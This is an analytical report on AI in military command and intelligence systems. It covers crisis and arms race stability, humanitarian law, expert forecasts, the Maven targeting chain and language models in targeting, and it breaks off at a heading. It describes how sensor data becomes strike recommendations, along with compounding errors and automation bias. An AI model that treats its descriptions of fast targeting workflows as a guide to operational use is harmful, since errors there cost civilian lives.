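# AI in Military Command and Intelligence (C4ISR): Effects on Crisis Stability, Arms Racing and the Protection of Civilians

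## C4ISR, AI decision support and the three tests applied to them

C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It covers a military's satellites and radars, the analysts who interpret what these collect, the networks that carry their reports, and the headquarters that issue orders. Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to much of this system, mainly to filter data, rank threats and propose actions. Specialists in arms control and the law of war disagree about whether that makes wars less likely or less cruel.

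Suppose a satellite that regularly photographs a border region (surveillance) picks up a large truck at the edge of a forest. A drone flies out to look at that spot more closely (reconnaissance). An analyst compares the pictures with older ones and with intercepted radio traffic, and concludes that the truck is a missile launcher and not a fuel tanker (intelligence). Communications links carry that conclusion to a headquarters, and computers store, match and display the data along the way. An officer with authority over the forces in the area decides whether to attack, keep watching or move troops out of the missile's range (command). Control turns that decision into coordinated action, for example by directing an aircrew to the place, keeping other aircraft clear and reporting back what happened.

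Data fusion is the step in which the analyst combines the satellite picture, the drone video and the radio intercept into one estimate of what is there. The same system must also provide early warning, which means detecting and assessing an incoming attack, such as a missile already in flight, in time to respond. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study from the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, lists the uses of AI here as intelligence gathering and analysis, early warning, and rapid simulations that generate recommended courses of action. It adds that a military could also use such software to feed false data to an opponent's sensors.

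### Decision support, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

AI decision support is software that filters data, assesses a situation or proposes actions, while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) explains that such software can describe, predict or recommend, though one program need not do all three. In the launcher example, it might flag the truck among thousands of images, predict where it will drive next, or suggest which aircraft could reach it. Software performs target nomination when it proposes a person, object or place for attack, before legal review and approval.

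Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon compares these with a general "target profile". A person therefore chooses the type of target but not the particular object the weapon hits. Such a weapon does not need AI. Air-defence systems that run on simple rules can qualify, and some writers count landmines.

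Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons and AI decision support in the targeting cycle, which they divide into setting goals, finding targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only while the mission is being carried out. Decision support can be used at any stage, although they judge that its use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational.

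The difference between autonomous weapons and decision support matters most when the machine is wrong. If a program mistakes a school bus for a launcher, an autonomous weapon will attack the bus unless something stops it, whereas a decision support system leads to an attack only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The two therefore need different safeguards. A military can restrict an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration of operation, and keep a way to shut it off. With decision support, the main safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, weakens that safeguard. An officer who approves every target the system nominates provides little check on its errors.

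The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how it is used. The crew of the American Patriot air-defence system can switch between a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

Nuclear launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Software that detects a missile launch informs whoever holds this authority but has no authority itself. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites the American government's 2022 commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, and the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. The Soviet Perimeter system, built during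 the Cold War, came closer to automating launch authority. By most accounts, it would notify the General Staff when it detected a nuclear attack. If no answer came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians still dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The ICRC goes further than requiring human control over launch orders and wants states to prohibit AI in nuclear command and control altogether.

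### Crisis stability

A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be fatal. Favaro and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Fear matters as much as ambition here. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who called the danger "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack." Two governments that both prefer peace may still fight because each suspects that the other is about to attack.

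A little algebra makes the logic exact. Let P be the value a government places on continued peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the enemy does, with P the highest and S the lowest. If the government puts the probability of an enemy attack at p, waiting is worth pS + (1 − p)P. Striking first looks better once

p > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose P is 0 and S is −100. If striking first helps so little that F is −95, the government would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If striking first would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, raising F to −40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Jervis points out that the early theorists concentrated on the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war, and neglected what leaders expect if peace continues. A government that expects only slow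 ruin from continued peace has a lower P, and so a lower threshold.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, keeps F close to S. Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities, widens the gap between them. Two countries might each have 100 missiles in silos at known locations, with three accurate warheads on each missile and two warheads needed to destroy a silo. Whichever country fires first can destroy the other's entire force with 67 missiles and have 33 left. Both know this, so crisis stability is weak. If the same warheads are on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike achieves nothing except to bring on retaliation. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives this contrast, between large land-based missiles and submarines, as the standard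 illustration of destabilising and stabilising weapons. The usual non-nuclear example of weak crisis stability is the outbreak of war in 1914, though Jervis warns that the history is ambiguous and fiercely disputed among scholars.

Escalation, an intended or unintended rise in a conflict's intensity or scope, can still happen when crisis stability is high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes. Not everyone agrees that more crisis stability is always better. Deterrence theorists stress wars that begin because an aggressor meets too little resistance, as in 1939. Some American strategists wanted Soviet missiles to stay vulnerable so that American threats on behalf of Western Europe would remain believable. They worried that two sides safe from each other's nuclear first strike might feel freer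 to fight at lower levels of violence. Jervis answers that nobody can guarantee a limited clash will stay limited, so any such clash carries some risk of nuclear war, which deters both sides from starting one.

### Arms race stability

Arms race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to expand or upgrade its forces in response to the other. It fails through the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe.

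Missile defence provides an example of each kind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the interceptors that the United States and the Soviet Union could build, so each had less reason to add missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The stability was partial, since both went on improving the missiles they had. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and deployed interceptors on land and at sea, aimed at limited attacks from countries such as North Korea. *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* (Altmann 2020) describes how Russia and China then worked on hypersonic glide vehicles, which can steer around the defences, and how the United States began new hypersonic programmes of its own in 2016. Altmann doubts that the interceptors would work against missiles carrying decoys, yet deploying them was enough to set off this response.

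Favaro and colleagues again limit their definition to nuclear forces. Under that definition, a contest between militaries to field the best AI counts as a failure of arms race stability only if it gives some government a reason to build more or better nuclear weapons.

### Humanitarian principles

Humanitarian principles limit the harm done by war. Their core is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the reasons for the war. They also require that human beings remain responsible for the use of force. Three rules of that law apply to almost any attack, and the launcher by the forest can illustrate them.

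Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. They may strike a missile launcher, for example, but not a fuel tanker delivering to a village. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. A person's status therefore depends on context and can change in seconds, which is one reason the ICRC thinks machines will struggle with the rule. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A launcher parked against an apartment block may therefore have to be left alone. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, for instance by using a smaller bomb, waiting until the street is empty, or calling off the strike when new information arrives.

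In the Second World War, some such limits held and others failed. The main belligerents in Europe never used poison gas on the battlefield. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities, but later bombed them on an enormous scale.

### The aims of arms control

The three tests trace back to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even enemies share interests in how they arm. They gave arms control three aims, which the Stimson Center calls its canonical objectives. The first, to avoid a war that neither side wants, corresponds to crisis stability. The second, to curtail the scope and violence of war if it comes, corresponds to humanitarian principles. The third, to reduce the costs and risks of preparing for war, corresponds to arms race stability.

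The fit is imperfect in places. A long war can kill many people even if every attack is lawful. Schelling's 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* conceded that this new kind of arms control might cost more than the existing arsenals, because forces that can survive an attack may be expensive.

Crisis stability concerns whether war starts, arms race stability concerns whether forces grow, and humanitarian principles concern how combatants use force once they are fighting. One technology can therefore do well by one standard and badly by another. Schelling observed that weapons that can destroy cities but cannot find the enemy's missiles are "inhumane" but tempt nobody to strike first. Favaro and colleagues describe the reverse trade-off, in which technology that helps armed forces obey the law may also make governments more willing to use conventional force, and so make crises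 more dangerous. The standards do converge on nuclear war, which would be a humanitarian catastrophe however it began.

C4ISR is especially hard to judge because the same information serves opposite purposes. Schelling wrote that whether to welcome reconnaissance satellites depends on whether they mainly warn a defender or mainly find targets for an attacker, and that the answer may change: "The friendly warning satellite appears, a year later, as a vicious targeting aid." A clearer picture of an adversary's launchers can reassure a government that no attack is coming or help it target them. Better surveillance can also show an aircrew that families live next to a target, or add another target to the list. The experts whom Favaro and colleagues consulted in 2021 expected AI in C4ISR to strengthen both crisis stability and arms race stability but weaken humanitarian principles. This report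 examines whether they were right on each count and how AI would produce these effects.

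## The 2022 expert forecast for AI in C4ISR

The forecast is based on a questionnaire about twelve military technologies, which thirty specialists in technology and security completed between September and November 2021. Favaro and colleagues found the experts through their own professional networks and paid each a fee. All thirty came from Western Europe or North America, and about three quarters had worked on the subject for more than ten years. In November the researchers presented early results to the experts in four small groups and collected more comments.

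Four of the twelve technologies were uses of AI in C4ISR, weapons, cyber operations and information warfare. The others were two military uses of quantum physics, anti-satellite capabilities, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, physical and cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology, the engineering of new or altered organisms.

The experts rated each technology's maturity in the United States, Russia and China on a nine-point scale, for 2021 and as they expected it to be in 2030 and 2040. They then answered 39 questions about its impact on a scale from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"), and could explain each score in writing. The stability questions covered only the United States' nuclear relationships with Russia and China, while the humanitarian questions covered any state or armed group.

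Thirty-two of the impact questions came in opposed pairs. An expert could answer, for example, that AI in C4ISR would do a lot to lengthen the time for decisions in a crisis and also a lot to shorten it. Favaro and colleagues compared the average strengthening score with the average weakening score on each of the three tests.

### What the experts expected

On that comparison, AI in C4ISR was the only technology to come out positive on arms race stability, and six of the twelve came out negative on everything. These are the results for AI in C4ISR and four of the others:

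| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR | Strengthen | Strengthen | Weaken |
| Quantum for C4ISR | Weaken | Strengthen | Strengthen |
| AI for weapons and effects | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken |
| Anti-satellite capabilities | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken |
| Synthetic biology | Weaken | Strengthen | Weaken |

Summaries of the study tend to report only its labels, which make the result look firmer than it was. Favaro and colleagues described AI for C4ISR as the most "neutral" of the twelve technologies because its average strengthening and weakening scores were close together on all three tests. Anti-satellite capabilities had the widest gap between the two scores. Synthetic biology scored worst on expected humanitarian harm by a wide margin, and the researchers discuss seven more technologies, including AI for weapons, in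 a crowded middle group. AI for C4ISR is not among them, so the experts presumably expected less harm from it than from most of the list.

A technology counts as strengthening crisis stability whenever its average positive score exceeds its average negative score, even if both are close to zero, so the label can mean very little. Synthetic biology has this label, for example, though few people would expect engineered pathogens to calm a nuclear confrontation.

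It is also unclear how much the experts agreed. Favaro and colleagues chart the mean score for every question but report the spread of answers only for technological maturity. A mean of 2.5 on impact could come from a group that broadly agreed or from two camps with opposite views.

The written comments suggest that the experts were divided. Much of the commentary on AI in C4ISR and arms races was unfavourable, despite the positive label. The experts expected the technology to create new offensive options and new ways to degrade an opponent's forces, and they thought a perceived American lead would push Russia and China to catch up. On the positive side, they mentioned better monitoring of arms control agreements, and American allies who could see threats more clearly and so deter them better. One expert suspected that governments might lose interest in arms control if they could learn more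 about a rival from surveillance than from formal cooperation.

The main argument that AI would help crisis stability was that commanders would be less likely to escalate by mistake if they had a clearer picture of events and their systems worked smoothly with those of their allies. But the experts thought this would depend on who had the technology and whether it worked as promised. They worried about hacking, faulty outputs, users who accept those outputs uncritically, and shorter decision times.

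The forecast was also mixed on humanitarian effects. Better information could help forces tell civilians from combatants and plan strikes that kill fewer bystanders. But badly tested or biased systems could lead to civilian deaths, and AI might provide "convenient cover for decision maker negligence."

The comparison with quantum technology for C4ISR is the most puzzling. Both technologies would gather and process information for commanders, yet the experts gave them opposite labels on arms races and humanitarian principles. The experts thought quantum sensors and communications would give commanders more accurate updates and more time to avoid unintended harm. They also feared that quantum sensors might expose submarines and so change which nuclear forces states buy. AI could plausibly do any of these things by combining data from ordinary sensors. The opposite labels may therefore reflect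 what each name brought to mind as much as any difference in what the technologies do.

### How the questions shaped the answers

In four pairs of questions on crisis stability, the experts judged whether a technology would improve or degrade nuclear command and control, the information available in a crisis, the time for decisions, and situational awareness. C4ISR is meant to supply information and situational awareness, so AI that worked at all was likely to score well on those two pairs. The experts also rated how far each technology could enable a disarming first strike, but that question had no positive counterpart.

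The arms race questions fit their subject less well. The paired questions covered regional stability in Europe and East Asia, existing agreements between the United States and Russia, non-proliferation treaties, and verification. None directly covered incentives to enlarge or improve nuclear forces, although the study's definition depends on those incentives. Experts who expected AI to make treaties easier to verify would have raised the arms race score, even if they also expected the same AI to make a rival's missiles easier to find.

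The questionnaire listed "decision support for targeting" and pattern-of-life analysis (studying a person's routines from surveillance data) under AI for weapons and effects, although armed forces run both through their C4ISR systems. The favourable result for AI in C4ISR therefore leaves out some of its most dangerous uses. The experts expected AI for weapons and effects to do harm on all three tests.

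Favaro and colleagues note a bias in their sample. Many of the effects the experts called positive would improve stability only by strengthening the United States or its allies against their rivals. Officials in Moscow or Beijing might well have scored the same effects as negative.

### The opposite rating from The Hague

Seven months before the Hamburg study appeared, van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about AI. In *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, they rated AI as harmful to both deterrence stability and crisis stability. They use "deterrence stability" to mean that both adversaries are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They argue that if neither sees any advantage in attacking first, neither has a reason for a prolonged arms race.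 Crisis stability exists when governments believe they will still be able to retaliate even if they do not respond to aggression immediately.

They argue that faster and better data analysis could harm deterrence stability by making a first strike feasible, and that compressed timeframes and biases in machine learning could harm crisis stability by leading to errors of judgement. They rate remote sensing separately, also as harmful, partly because AI could help sensors detect hidden and mobile missile launchers.

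Van Hooft and colleagues drew these ratings from the literature on nuclear strategy, not from a poll. They used expert interviews to judge how easily states could produce, acquire, deploy and use each technology. They also chose technologies that seemed to promise a clear military advantage, and considered only the uses that bear on strategic stability. They rated all ten technologies, including missile defence, as harmful in both respects. Someone who looks for dangers in this way will find them, and the ratings do not allow for benefits that might outweigh the harm.

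Van Hooft and colleagues disagree with Hamburg less than the opposite labels suggest. They recommend hotlines, technical cross-checks and good situational awareness, "preferably shared", to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They therefore accept that better information can calm a crisis, but they worry about its use to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

The earlier first-strike calculation shows how both can be right about the same system. In that example, a war in which the government struck first had a value (F) of −40, and striking made sense only if the probability of an enemy attack (p) exceeded 40 per cent. A government that puts p at 30 per cent will therefore wait. Now suppose it acquires AI that improves its warning and tracking. Better warning shows that some suspicious movements are harmless, so its estimate of p falls to 20 per cent. Better tracking lets it destroy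 more of the enemy's missiles, so F rises to −15 and the threshold falls to 15 per cent. Striking first is now the better choice because p exceeds the new threshold, even though the government thinks an attack is less likely than before.

Most of the Hamburg questions on crisis stability concern the quality of information and the time to use it, which mainly affect p. Van Hooft and colleagues focus on whether nuclear forces can survive, which determines F. Neither approach establishes whether AI in general stabilizes or destabilizes crises, because that depends on which effect is larger for a particular pair of countries.

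Three years later, HCSS returned to the subject in *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), which examined AI alongside hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, directed energy and space systems. It considered three ways such technologies might affect stability: by enabling a first strike, by disrupting an opponent's command and control, or by protecting a state's own ability to retaliate. Protecting the ability to retaliate could be stabilising, because a government that can hide its launchers has less reason to fire them early. But this category also includes missile defences, which may make the other side doubt its own ability to retaliate, and the delegation of launch authority, possibly to machines.

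Their overall verdict was again negative. They argue that leaders dislike being vulnerable and will use new technology to limit the damage an enemy could do, above all by threatening the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy may read this as preparation for a first strike. But they also describe discussion of new technologies and nuclear weapons as "often both alarmist and unspecific."

Ellison and colleagues also surveyed 25 experts from South Asia, East Asia, South Africa, Europe and North America. This gave them a wider range of viewpoints than Hamburg had, but the survey cannot settle whether AI would improve or harm stability. The experts rated each technology from 1 to 5 by the size of its impact on stability, and Ellison and colleagues report the share who answered 4 or 5. An expert could have given AI a 5 for greatly improving stability or for being disastrous for it. The 2025 report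 also does not independently confirm the 2022 one, since Tim Sweijs helped to write both.

Neither HCSS framework includes a humanitarian test, so there is no competing assessment to compare with the Hamburg result on that criterion. The lack of a competing assessment does not make the Hamburg result more reliable.

### What expert judgement can establish

The survey had only thirty experts, and most of them did not rate every technology. Favaro and colleagues asked for people who could assess at least five of the twelve technologies and let them skip the rest. If all thirty had answered every question, including those on maturity, the survey would have collected 17,280 scores. It collected about 8,000, or roughly fourteen experts' worth per technology.

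If individual scores on a question had a standard deviation of 1.2 points (an invented but reasonable figure), the standard error of a mean from fourteen people would be 1.2 / √14, or about 0.3 points. The strengthening and weakening averages for AI in C4ISR nearly match, so another fourteen experts might have produced a different label. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the experts as a random sample, which Favaro and colleagues acknowledge they were not.

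Net scores hide the size of opposing effects, a deeper problem that surveying more experts would not fix. If one technology scores 4.0 for strengthening crisis stability and 3.9 for weakening it, and another scores 0.3 and 0.2, both have a net score of +0.1. But the first could greatly strengthen or weaken stability in a crisis, while the second would have little effect. Averages are also poorly suited to nuclear crises, because a warning system that reassures leaders in ninety-nine crises and misleads them in the hundredth may deserve a high average score and still be unacceptable.

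There is also little reason to expect experts to be good at this kind of forecast. Favaro and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that specialists generally predict political events poorly. They also cite a review of military technology forecasts from the 1990s, which found fairly high accuracy overall but lower accuracy for technologies that collect and process information, as C4ISR does. The researchers suspect that their choice of 2040 as the survey's end date helps to explain why the experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready by then.

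Experts have almost no experience of nuclear crises with which to correct such judgements. Ellison and colleagues recall how the American strategist Alain Enthoven replied to a military officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

For these reasons, the experts' comments are more useful than their scores. Researchers can test in exercises, or check against actual wars, a claim that AI will shorten decision times or that users will accept its errors, but they cannot test a net score of "strengthen" in the same way.

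The forecast is also old by the standards of AI. The experts answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before the release of ChatGPT. They said the main barriers to AI in C4ISR included its lack of judgement and its inability to infer the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. Armed forces have since begun to use large language models, which can summarise intelligence reports and argue for a course of action. The questionnaire mentioned simulations that recommend actions, but nobody asked the experts how staff officers would respond to a system that could explain and defend its advice.

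## How sensor data becomes a recommended action

A modern headquarters runs many programs in sequence, and each can go wrong in its own way, though the Hamburg survey treated AI in C4ISR as one technology. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics should name the system they object to, because a fault in one kind of military software may not exist in another. The example of the truck at the edge of the forest can show how the programs fit together and where they fail.

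### From image to track

The chain begins with collection. A satellite photographs a strip of borderland, producing an image labeled with a time and place. Clouds may cover the forest, or the satellite may pass an hour before the truck arrives, and later steps cannot recover what the camera missed. Usually, though, the problem is too much data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images.

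A classifier therefore searches the image first. Developers train this kind of program on thousands of pictures that people have labelled, until its labels match theirs. Given a new image, it draws a box around each object of interest and gives each box a label, such as "missile launcher", and a score between 0 and 1. On the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, the boxes appear in yellow on the user's screen.

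The classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 match their labels. If it was trained on pictures of the desert and the army moves it to a snowy forest, perhaps only five in ten will match, even though the scores remain just as high.

According to Bloomberg figures from 2024, relayed by the news service Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. The software has improved since then. The figures also seem to count only real tanks, so they don't show how often Maven mistook a tractor for a tank, an error that matters more for civilians.

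Data fusion software takes in the classifier's output, drone video, radio intercepts and written reports. It works out which of these concern the same object and combines them into a track, a running record of that object's position, movement and probable type. It may mistakenly merge two trucks into one track or split one truck into two. It also relies on stored records, such as lists of military sites and hospitals, which go out of date. If the army turned a barracks into a school three years ago and nobody updated the entry, a truck parked outside will seem more likely to be military than it is.

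Before such software, people did this work by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this method "swivel chair" analysis, because analysts turn between screens and retype what they read into another system.

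### From track to recommendation

An analyst or a program next assesses identity and intent, using the track and its surroundings to judge whether the truck is a launcher, whether it belongs to the neighbouring army, and whether its crew is preparing to fire, hiding or training. A second drone flight can often establish what the truck is, but no camera can show the crew's orders. Software can only compare the crew's behaviour with past behaviour, and surprise attacks are too rare to provide many examples. Errors at this step are especially dangerous in a crisis because a government uses the result to estimate p, the probability that the enemy is about to attack.

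Ranking turns a long list of assessed objects into a short one. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give a target's military value, how soon it will move and who lives nearby. If the system has no recent data on where civilians are, a launcher beside an apartment block may get the same rank as one in an empty field. People may never look at objects near the bottom of the list, so they can miss a launcher that the software ranks too low.

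The system then matches the top targets with possible responses. CSIS describes public demonstrations of Maven in which a user selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Software can improve planning at this stage. According to GAO, American planners used to work out operations and supplies separately and compare the results in slide decks. After the Pentagon linked the two data systems, planners could see at once whether a proposed operation would run short of supplies.

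Proposed courses of action can fail because the data is stale, for instance if the recommended aircraft left for another mission ten minutes ago. They can also fail because they leave out options. Wood and colleagues warn of framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented alters the decision. If a screen offers three ways to strike the launcher and no option to keep watching it, the most important decision, whether to strike at all, has already been made.

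Some designs leave very few steps between detection and firing. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles on a firing range. He said that when the software identifies one as a tank, that "generates the fire mission", the request for artillery to engage. Software trained on motionless wrecks on one range may do much worse against camouflaged vehicles in a village.

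A person then receives the recommendation and approves it, rejects it or asks for another look. That person can weigh only the evidence that reaches the screen, in the time available, so they can't consider a pickup truck that the classifier missed or a village official's warning that was never entered in the database.

After a strike, sensors image the site again and analysts record the damage. Developers may use these records to retrain the classifier. But if the classifier mistook a fuel tanker for a launcher, an analyst may record the burnt-out wreck as a launcher too, because the two can look much alike, and the mistake then becomes a training example. The records are also lopsided, because they cover the targets that were struck and may omit launchers that the system overlooked.

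### Compounding error

Suppose that detection, fusion, assessment, ranking and the choice of options each come out right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

Nearly a quarter of recommendations would therefore contain at least one error, although no single step fails more than one time in twenty. If detection were 60 per cent accurate, as reported for Maven, and the other four steps stayed at 95 per cent, only 49 per cent of recommendations would be free of errors. With the 30 per cent detection accuracy reported for snow, that share would fall to 24 per cent. Both figures assume that no analyst corrects the detections.

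Errors are independent if a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. That is doubtful here because the steps share images, databases and sometimes models. Snow that causes a classification error may also cause an error in the assessment, and an outdated entry for a barracks can cause errors in both fusion and ranking.

Shared data does not necessarily lower the chain's accuracy below 77 per cent. If all five steps fail on the same difficult cases, the whole chain is right 95 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, so they add up to 25 per cent and the chain is right 75 per cent of the time, only slightly less than 77 per cent.

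Shared errors are hard to spot. Independent mistakes tend to produce contradictions that prompt an analyst to look again, as when a classifier labels a truck a launcher but an intercepted call mentions a fuel delivery. When all the evidence comes from one bad image, it is consistent, so the analyst has no such prompt to recheck it.

Suppose an analyst writes a note based on the satellite image, and the database stores the note as a separate report. If two independent reports are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, both will be wrong once in 400 cases. But if the note repeats what the image seemed to show, both will be wrong once in 20 cases. A fusion program that treats them as independent will underestimate the risk that both are wrong by a factor of 20.

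Human review can stop errors from passing through the chain. A reviewer who caught half of the faulty recommendations would cut their share from 23 per cent to about 11 per cent. But to catch them, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the chain, such as footage from a new drone flight or a call to somebody who knows the area.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. Project Maven produces classifiers, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the classifiers' output and act on it. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since.

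Use of Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

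Officials told Harper that a shortage of secure computing power was among their biggest problems, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The shortage could slow the retraining that classifiers need when the terrain, the weather or the enemy's equipment changes.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025, six months after its communications agency set out the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) describes the purchase as one of the fastest in NATO's history. The system met all the technical requirements of NATO's operational command on 22 June 2026, and a separate board cleared it for classified networks. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) adds that it can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta.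 Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that NATO keeps the data on its own servers and that more than 50 applications went into use on the platform during 2025.

The Hamburg experts hoped that allies with compatible systems would be less likely to escalate by mistake, and a common platform is a step towards compatibility. But it can also spread one wrong track to many headquarters at once, where officers may take the repetition for independent confirmation. Janes reported that Vice Admiral Morley said of the platform NATO has bought, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

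### Gains in speed and staffing

The best-known figures come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with software companies. Soldiers practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the exercises for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She interviewed participants and attended a development exercise in June 2023.

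Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regarded it as the most efficient in American military history. Army leaders hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

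The hundredfold saving in staff does not come from a controlled comparison. The Iraq cell worked in a real war against people who were trying to hide, while the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so her study does not define "performance" or give error rates. AI also does not account for all of the saving. Without Maven, the army units that coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images and handled requests and approvals manually. Direct access and digital forms would have saved a great deal of time even without a classifier.

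The exercises also provide some evidence that soldiers viewed the algorithms with healthy scepticism. Soldiers noticed that the algorithms did worse when the weather changed, and they worked with developers to improve them. Operators sometimes switched an algorithm off when its accuracy fell. Such problems are easier to notice on a training range, where somebody knows what the targets really are.

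Central Command told GAO that new ways of sharing and processing data let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. GZERO Media (2026) similarly reports a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. The CSIS and GZERO figures both go back to the journalist Katrina Manson, so they do not confirm each other.

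All these numbers measure output. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no test of either. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that people are gradually losing the ability to cross-check.

### Where language models fit

Large language models were added to this chain later than classifiers, which detect objects such as trucks in images. They mostly help people make sense of the detections and reports that follow. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draw up courses of action. Language models are therefore now part of the assessment and planning steps, where there is the least evidence and errors are hardest to check.

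According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven users can ask a model questions about documents they upload, work with AI assistants that have access to military data, and build new functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is slow to do manually.

A classifier's wrong label comes with a score, but a language model's mistake can appear in a fluent sentence with no sign of doubt. Suppose a classifier has labelled three trucks as launchers with scores of 0.6, and a language model summarises this as "three launchers near the border". The summary leaves out the uncertainty, so the next officer in the chain has no reason to look for it. Language models may also recommend different actions from those a human staff would choose, a possibility researchers have tested in simulated crises.

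Until at least early 2026, the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon then demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not establish which of them would replace Claude in Maven.

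Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He was worried about supply, but dependence on one model can also cause related errors at several stages. If the same model summarises reports, interprets the enemy's intentions and drafts options, a single quirk can affect all three tasks.

### CJADC2

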